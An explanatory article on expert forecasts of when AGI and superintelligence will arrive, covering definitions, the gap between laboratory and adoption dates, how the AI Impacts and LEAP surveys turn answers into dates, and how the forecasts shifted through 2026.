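# Expert forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, and how they depend on the speed of technology adoption

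## What is being forecast, and what counts as arrival

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters try to estimate when machines will reach stated levels of ability, and they focus mostly on two. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence (often shortened to ASI) is AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. AI researchers, economists, professional forecasters and the companies that build the systems have predicted dates for one or both, and their predictions differ by decades.

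Part of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, observe that even colleagues with the same background and evidence can disagree widely about dates. Much of the rest arises because forecasters are answering different questions. They may mean different systems by "AGI", or agree on the system but forecast different moments in its history.

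### AGI and superintelligence

In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has petitioned to halt the development of superintelligence, similarly defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

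*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher standard by comparing the machine with large groups of experts instead of single people. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs a tenth of the time or less. The definition fixes the year because people become more capable as their tools improve. If there were no limit on their tools, the experts could, in principle, build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so no machine could ever meet the definition.

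Definitions of AGI vary just as much. Genewein and colleagues mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines this as unaided machines that outperform humans in every possible task. That condition is much harder to meet, so a respondent who expects a machine of median human ability in 2030 could, without contradiction, give a far later date for HLMI. Sarma and colleagues note that an earlier survey, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, used the same term for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

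Existing systems fit none of these levels neatly. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and they cite a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts as an example of what the best models can do. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can ever build it, while 5.9% answered that superintelligence already exists.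 The poll is small, but its respondents disagreed even though they were given the same definition and were judging the same systems.

### Four dates for one system

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, its arrival can be dated in several ways. Suppose that in 2029 a company finishes training a system that can do most office work as well as a competent professional, but only the company's own engineers use it. In 2031, after security testing and a wait for enough data-center capacity, the company puts it on sale. Customers then have to rewrite procedures, settle who is liable for its mistakes, and learn which work to give it. By 2036 half of all office workers in rich countries use it for a large part of the week. In 2042 economists find its effect in national productivity figures. Forecasts of 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2042 could all be counted as correct, depending on whether arrival means the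 end of training, commercial release, widespread use or a measurable effect on productivity.

The first of those years is the laboratory date, when a system with the stated ability first exists anywhere, released or not. The year 2036 is an adoption date, when a stated share of people, firms or working hours uses the system. An adoption date means little without the share and the unit. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the site Second Thoughts, cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Wide use will therefore arrive years earlier if it is measured by people rather than by hours.

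Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, separating when a capability exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They add that computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct. Actual forecasts show the same split. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, along with annual economic growth of 2.5%, which is well within the country's historical range.

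Specialists mix up these dates too. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which engineers could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Sarma and colleagues say that milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question is when every occupation becomes automatable, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest survey round, makes clear. Both milestones are therefore about feasibility, so the long gap between researchers' dates for them cannot simply be the time firms would need to install the machines.

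Superintelligence could also arrive before earlier systems are widely used. The imaginary company could finish a superintelligent successor in 2033, three years before half of office workers use the first system. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects something like this. In *My AI Opinions* he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of existing by 2034. He then estimates two intervals from that date. His median is ten years for the "diffusion gap", which lasts until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, and four years for the "superhuman gap", which lasts until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Adding the medians gives roughly 2038 for superhuman AI and 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs. These dates are only a rough guide, because medians of separate estimates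 do not strictly add.

### From invention to diffusion

The vocabulary for what happens between the laboratory and the economy comes from an older literature on how innovations spread. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor adapted it to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in which they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades. They distinguish four stages:

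1. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do.
2. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use.
3. Adoption is the decision of one person or firm to start using a technology.
4. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through a population, including the changes in work, organization and law that make it useful.

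A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell gives an example from legal practice. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation. Adoption happens when one firm decides to buy the tool, and diffusion has happened when law firms use it widely. The laboratory date belongs to the invention stage. A date for widespread adoption falls somewhere in the diffusion stage, and effects on output come later still.

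People confuse access with use partly because online software turns inventions into products very quickly. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that a developer can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, yet most of them may ignore it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

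### Three ways adoption enters a forecast

Some definitions of arrival depend on adoption. "Transformative AI", a term that the analyst Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016, is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that never leaves the laboratory cannot meet this definition, however capable it is. Slow adoption therefore directly delays arrival for forecasters who use this definition, but not for those who forecast when the AI will first exist in a laboratory.

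The speed of adoption may still affect when superintelligence arrives. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after a few hours of play against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have taken some twenty years to develop because engineers had to test each stage on real roads. If superintelligence requires learning from real-world use, developers must wait for people to use each generation of AI before they can build the next, and slow adoption delays the date when a laboratory first builds superintelligence. If learning like AlphaZero's is enough, a laboratory could get there with few outside users. Customers also supply revenue for computing hardware, and AI developers are adopters themselves when they use their own models to write code and run experiments. Alexander suggests that even a superintelligence might be unable to advance technology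 by a century in one year if each generation of tools must spread before anyone can invent the next.

Third, forecasters can use adoption figures, present or past, as evidence without making any claim about cause. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate how far off a laboratory milestone was. The milestone was AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This treats revenue as a sign of ability, assuming that customers pay more for systems that can do more.

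The history of other technologies provides the same kind of evidence by analogy. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first used electricity, but they warn against assuming that AI will show the same lag. Alexander reasons from the personal computer, which he estimates took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He judges that AI has spread faster so far, and arrives at his ten-year median for the diffusion gap. Such analogies change only the forecaster's estimate. They also start from the point when a useful product exists, so they help in estimating the adoption date but are little help in estimating how long the invention itself will take.

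### An argument for earlier dates

These distinctions matter for an argument that experts' dates for superintelligence are too late. The version below is a reconstruction from claims that people usually make separately:

1. Experts give a date for human-level AI or for superintelligence.
2. Technologies already in use spread faster than technologies still in the laboratory, and AI is already in use.
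3. Information now travels faster than it did when earlier technologies spread, so intervals taken from the past are too long.

The conclusion is that the event will come sooner than the experts expect. Each of the last two steps seems somewhat plausible at first. Hundreds of millions of people already have the accounts and devices they would need to use a better model. A developer can also replace the model behind a website overnight, whereas a factory owner who switched to electricity had to buy motors.

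Whether the conclusion follows depends first on the kind of date in step 1. Faster spread shortens the wait for an adoption date almost by definition. It brings a laboratory date forward only if use feeds back into development, through lessons from practice, revenue or faster research. Step 2 also conflates current AI with superintelligence. The AI now in use is a set of chatbots and coding agents, and superintelligence would be a different system that nobody has invented yet. Experience with current AI may help people adopt superintelligence faster without making it any easier to build.

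Step 3 assumes that the experts based their dates on historical intervals and did not allow for faster communication. A researcher who watched ChatGPT reach 100 million users in two months may have already allowed for it, in which case a further correction would count the same fact twice. The correction also assumes that technologies diffuse faster today than they used to, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

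### Forecasts in late 2026

Published forecasts now run from 2027 to the middle of the century. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely exist in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. They were writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose model had pointed to 2034 for superintelligence at the start of the year, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of the 2027 research milestone at somewhat under one half. The much larger group of researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine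 intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. In the Cybernews poll, 12.7% of respondents expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years.

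## How survey answers are turned into a date

AI Impacts calculated 2042 as the year when the chance of HLMI reaches 50%. The survey team asked each researcher for three estimates, fitted a curve to them, averaged everyone's curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Some of these steps hardly affect the result, but others can move it by decades, especially the choice of which of two similar questions to report.

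### The questions

AI Impacts chooses its experts by where they have published, not by reputation. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it listed everyone who had published during 2022 at five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 92% of them and invited them all, and 2,778 replied. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. In the previous round, it asked for "current best guesses" and gave a typical completion time of 15 minutes, according to the welcome page of the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The answers are therefore quick judgments by people who know the technology well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, cautions that these experts in AI research may lack general skill in forecasting.

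Respondents to the HLMI question forecast when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They must ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and the instructions include "Think feasibility, not adoption." Their answers are therefore close to the date when machines could first do every task in a laboratory, though a machine that cost more than a human worker would not count.

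Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the date is conditional. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a war or other disaster that would prevent it by then. Her overall probability of HLMI by 2042 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. People who quote the survey usually leave out the condition, which slightly overstates respondents' confidence in the date.

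AI Impacts asks for the three estimates in two formats and assigns each respondent to one of them at random:

- In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.
- In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two question formats produce different curves, which they would not do if researchers had settled probabilities in mind. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the difference by reanalysing the raw 2023 answers. The median respondent asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away. Among those asked for a probability, the median for 20 years was only 30%, and it took 40 years to reach 50%. The difference is just as clear for a single job, retail sales. Respondents who gave probabilities had a median of 50% for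 its automation by 2043, while about 85% of those who gave years put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

After curve fitting, the 2023 answers put HLMI 34 years away in the fixed-years format and 17 years away in the other. AI Impacts combined the two into 24 years, or 2047. Using only one format would have given 2057 or 2040, with the same researchers and the same definition of HLMI. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not specific to the 2023 sample.

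### From three answers to one curve

A respondent's three answers don't cover every year, so AI Impacts fills in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution, a curve statisticians often use for waiting times. Its cumulative form starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%. Two parameters control its shape and how far it stretches into the future. The fitting program chooses the values that minimize the sum of the three squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's.

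The team then averages the curves vertically by taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities for each year. These means form a new curve, the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which this curve crosses 50%.

A small example shows why that year can differ from what a typical respondent thinks. Suppose that three people each have an exponential curve, the simplest member of the gamma family. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

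1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the person's median, the time at which the chance reaches 50%. Let the three medians be 5, 20 and 80 years. After 17.3 years, the three curves stand at about 91%, 45% and 14%, and these average 50%. The AI Impacts method would therefore report 17.3 years. The median of the three medians is 20 years, and their mean is 35. All three figures are correct summaries of the same opinions.

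The three methods respond very differently to extreme answers. If the most skeptical person's median changes from 80 years to 800, the mean of the medians jumps from 35 to 275. The median of the medians stays at 20, and the 50% point of the averaged curve moves only from 17.3 to 21.8 years. In 2023, a few respondents entered such enormous numbers that the mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310, and the mean for full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000. An average of years is useless for data like these. An average of probabilities is much safer, because each person's answer must be between 0% and 100%.

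Averaging also stretches the curve. In the example, the averaged curve reaches 10% after 1.8 years and 90% only after 142 years, whereas the middle respondent's own curve reaches those levels after 3 and 66 years. The extra width comes from disagreement between the three people, which the average combines with each person's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a separate survey, questions the same experts repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each accounted for roughly half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts. A slowly rising aggregate curve could come from thousands of unsure researchers or from confident ones who contradict each other, and the 50% year doesn't show which.

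### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

Adamczewski made several of these choices differently when analysing the 2023 answers. The table compares the years in which the resulting curves reach 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, FAOL only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

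(His rerun of the original method puts the 50% year for FAOL six years before the published figure of 2116.)

The choice of curve mattered least, although some of the original fits were poor. A curve with two parameters can match two answers exactly, but usually not three. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. When he substituted curves that pass through all three answers, the aggregate barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

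Replacing the mean probability for each year with the median had a larger effect, mainly at the ends of the curve. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and finishes above it, so it is more concentrated around the middle, as in the example of the three respondents. That helps explain why the pooled curve reaches 80% slightly sooner than the original HLMI curve, even though it reaches 50% a quarter of a century later. But he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and he calls the mean a reasonable option.

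Combining survey answers requires deciding how much weight to give extreme ones. If two people give chances of 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%. Some forecasting researchers prefer to convert probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which in this case drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. That method doesn't work on the raw survey data, because many respondents' curves sit at practically 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such curve pulls the combined result to the same extreme. Adamczewski could apply it only after capping the extremes. He found that the ordinary mean gives about the same result as the geometric method when every forecast below 10% counts as 10% and every forecast above 90% counts as 90%. Capping forecasts this way discards much of what confident respondents were trying to express, which is a loss only if their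 confidence is justified.

The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073 because he chose to pool HLMI with FAOL, treating them as versions of one question and giving them equal weight. Considered separately, the two questions have nearly the same 50% years under his method as under the original one, so the later date does not correct an arithmetic mistake.

He had a practical reason for pooling the answers. Among 20 articles citing the 2023 results, he found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had acknowledged the problem a round earlier in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), writing that the headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about FAOL. Still, pooling makes sense only if respondents understood both questions to be about the same event. Otherwise,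 the pooled date of 2073 doesn't estimate when either event will happen.

Adamczewski is most confident about showing how widely the answers range, a change that doesn't affect the date. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automatable. For 2103, they gave chances from 25% to 100%. The charts in the original paper have a narrow shaded band around the average, which a casual reader could mistake for a sign of consensus. The band is a confidence interval for the average, so it narrows as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much.

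### Why every job gets a later date than every task

In the latest round, according to Portfolio, researchers gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2098, 56 years later than their date for HLMI. The gap is the smallest so far. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

The forecasts put FAOL later than HLMI, which is odder than the size of the gap between them. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. If anything, FAOL is easier to meet because the machines don't have to have been built yet, so it should arrive at the same time as HLMI or earlier.

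AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts does not come from asking different kinds of people. It does not come from the curve fitting either, because it already appears in the raw 2023 answers in both formats. Respondents who named years expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years and of FAOL in 70 years. Respondents who named probabilities gave HLMI a median chance of 50% within 40 years, but gave FAOL only 10% within 50 years.

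Slow adoption is not the explanation either, if respondents followed their instructions. The full text of the FAOL question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", as does the HLMI question. AI Impacts omits this instruction from the shorter version on its summary page for the 2023 round, which makes it easy to misread FAOL, as Sarma and colleagues did. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, because words like "occupation" and "labor" bring to mind employers, licenses and unions. But nobody measured how many did, so the 56 years can't be used to estimate how long AI will take to spread.

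The survey team does not know what causes the gap. In the 2023 paper, the team suggested that people may respond differently to different descriptions of one event, or may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. It also pointed to two differences in how it asked the questions.

One possible reason for the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. The published curves, under the original method, give HLMI slightly more than a 50% chance by 2051 and FAOL a 20% chance. If the missing assumption were the only difference, respondents would have to believe, roughly, that there is a 60% chance of a disruption that prevents full automation by 2051. By 2110 the figures are 80% and 50%, which would imply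 a chance of a little under 40%. The implied chance could fall if some disruptions only delay automation. But a 60% chance of disaster within 28 years would be a very bleak forecast from a group in which most people told the same survey that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, so the assumption probably explains at most part of the gap.

The other difference is that the FAOL question came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for that too. After this exercise, a respondent has in mind a specific job that is very hard to automate, and the date for "all occupations" cannot be earlier than the date for that job. Someone who reads "every task" without the exercise may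 picture ordinary work and overlook the hardest cases.

This explanation fits both the direction of the gap and a pattern in the answers. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that many respondents put the chance of FAOL close to zero and many others put it close to 100%, while answers about HLMI were not so strongly split. The FAOL answers would split this way if some respondents had thought of a job they believe machines will never do well, but a real disagreement about the limits of machines would produce the same pattern. AI Impacts could distinguish between the two by giving a random half of respondents the FAOL question without the preceding series of questions.

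Another part of the 2023 survey somewhat supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty to cover the rest at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But the projection assumes that progress won't speed up, and it is for human-level performance in single areas, which is a much lower bar than performing every human task.

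The HLMI date agrees better with what researchers report about their own fields, but that does not show that it is right. Asking about occupations instead of tasks should not move a well-formed forecast by half a century. Adamczewski mentions that expert opinion on this subject may be "undefined or unstable", meaning that many researchers may have no fixed view and may form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

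### When the question is about other panelists

LEAP had a different problem, because it asked for one quantity and reported another. One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that took an experienced person eight hours in 2025, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. As in the AI Impacts questions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people have adopted it.

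LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, rather than how likely each scenario was. No measurement can settle which of three long descriptions has come true, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted the votes well. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an analysis by the blogger titotal, says researchers also ask about other people's opinions to make it easier for respondents to be honest about their own.

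The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain of that candidate's victory.

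Two imaginary panelists show how far apart the two quantities can be. The first is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to exaggerate it and vote for "rapid". She answers 23%, although she thinks there is no chance of the rapid scenario. The second sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will vote for it, and otherwise expects no votes for it at all. The average share over his possible futures is

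0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%,

so he could give the same answer. He could just as reasonably answer 0%, which is the single most likely result. The vote share equals the probability only if panelists in 2030 all agree on what happened and if respondents report an average over possible futures. The question did not tell them to, and experts who already disagree about what AI can do today are unlikely to be unanimous in 2030.

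One LEAP report author at first defended the use of probabilities, arguing that the question used a known technique in which a crowd's later judgment substitutes for the truth. By December 2, the institute had changed the wording in both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate, but it makes the result less useful for estimating how likely rapid progress is.

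The correction did not address another complaint in the post. The slowest scenario already includes considerable progress, so a respondent who expected AI to stagnate had to choose it, and may have raised their other estimates after seeing it described as slow. The LEAP author replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some respondents believed AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show that the scale had no influence, which would require a second version of the question with a different scale. These objections apply to the scenario question, while most LEAP questions are ordinary forecasts about events that the institute can check.

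### Who answers and who is missing

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of the people with working email addresses responded. For the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

Those rates are low but not unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A recent survey of AI researchers, larger than the 2023 round, had a response rate of 4%. The rate matters less than whether people who ignored the invitation hold different views from those who accepted. To limit that risk, AI Impacts pays respondents $50, sends many reminders, and describes the subject only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95%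 of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the content. These precautions mostly address the suspicion that people worried about human extinction are overrepresented. They do less to rule out a bias in the dates, since a survey about "the future of AI progress" might appeal most to researchers who expect a lot of progress.

AI Impacts has checked response rates for some groups. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and they expect HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would give a slightly earlier date. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to opinions about extremely bad outcomes, but that finding does not cover forecasts of when HLMI will arrive.

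According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications and these companies have published less and less at the conferences it uses. This gap is harder to measure than the others but is the most important, since these employees work with the most capable systems before anyone else sees them and may well expect HLMI sooner than academics do. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence, although executives do not necessarily speak for their staff.

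Adding the missing employees might change the published date less than one would think. Suppose that they should make up a tenth of the sample, and that on average they give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, compared with 50% among everyone else. The combined figure for 2042 would be

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%.

The 2023 curve rose by about two percentage points a year before it reached 50%. At that rate, the 50% date would move about two years earlier. The effect is small because the method gives every respondent the same weight, whether they train the most advanced models or study an unrelated branch of machine learning. A reader who thinks company researchers know much more than the other respondents has reason to give their forecasts extra weight, which would make the date considerably earlier. However, these researchers may be biased toward early dates, because their employers raise money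 on the promise of rapid progress and many of the researchers own shares.

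## What the surveys found about human-level AI

Surveys of AI researchers go back more than fifty years, and until 2022 most of them put human-level AI several decades away. In the longest series, run by AI Impacts, the forecast date then moved 17 years closer between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2024. Surveys in 2026 produced widely different dates. In February, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median date of 2033. That spring, a broader panel of experts gave 2050, even though its definition of AGI was in some ways easier to meet.

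### Early polls

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, reported one of the first polls in 1973. He had asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Hardly anyone expected it in less than 20 years, and most answers were divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The middle answer, 50 years, corresponded to the early 2020s.

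In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI. Most expected human-level AI in the coming decades, though they disagreed strongly about the timing and order of the steps toward it. They were an unusual group, since few AI researchers worked on AGI at the time.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. Their definition of human-level AI covers only most professions, a much lower bar than the one AI Impacts later used. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among respondents at two AGI conferences and 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. It was 2050 both for members of the Greek AI association and for the 29 people who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. Across all four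 groups, the median year for a 90% chance was 2075.

### One question in four rounds

AI Impacts has asked its HLMI question in nearly the same words since 2016, which makes its series the best record of how opinion has changed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which drew responses from 352 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years after the survey. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Most respondents already thought the field was accelerating, with 65% saying that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and 11% saying the first.

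Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers from the same two conferences in late 2019. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. Zhang's team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, a first for this kind of survey. The newly contacted researchers held much the same views on advanced AI as the 2016 respondents, but expected many narrower milestones sooner.

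The 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, produced a forecast similar to the one from 2016. Grace reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, which the team's later paper gives as 2060. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six years of that eight-year drop came from the time between the surveys.

The large shift came in the next AI Impacts survey, in October 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The 50% date for HLMI moved up to 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the shift since the previous year's survey at 13 years. Some of it might come from a change in who was eligible, because AI Impacts had expanded its list from two publication venues to six. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the wider pool gave similar answers about existential risk, which is mildly reassuring but does not show that researchers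 from the added venues gave similar dates for HLMI.

The latest results come from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026. It invited researchers who had published at the same six venues during 2023, and analyzed 1,580 responses. The 50% date for HLMI was now 2042. This five-year shift is smaller than the previous one but easier to interpret, because the question and the list of venues stayed the same. The main weakness of the comparison is that a smaller share of researchers replied, and the drop may have been larger among some kinds of researchers than others.

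Since 2016, the forecast time until HLMI has fallen from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 come from revised forecasts. Portfolio reports that the median chance researchers gave to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power rose from 5% to 10% between the last two survey rounds.

All of these answers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and finds that AI researchers expected slower progress than occurred. If respondents have noticed this, the same survey would probably give an earlier date today, though it is hard to say how much earlier.

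The date has moved earlier in every round, which is a reasonable but limited basis for expecting it to move again. A researcher who expects to say 2037 next year has no good reason to say 2042 now, so a forecast that always moves in one direction was probably too late to begin with. But the first revision was tiny, and both large ones followed the release of ChatGPT. Researchers may have taken two years to absorb one big surprise. Each round also draws on a new list of authors, so the totals don't show how many people revised their own forecasts.

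### The surveys of 2026

LEAP asked its panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026, in its eighth round of questions. Its organizer published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
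- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI in several ways. The system needs no robots, may fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost more than a person. However, LEAP's definition requires a commercial release, so the forecast date could be some time after a laboratory first builds such a system.

LEAP first asked experts for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record, also gave 80%, and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

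Quoting the 2050 date without its condition makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. Including the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100, the probability by 2050 is 40%. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional date is roughly 2057. This is an approximation, since it combines medians from two questions and interpolates linearly between two points. It is still fairer to compare 2057 than 2050 with the AI Impacts date of 2042, which is not conditional on HLMI ever arriving.

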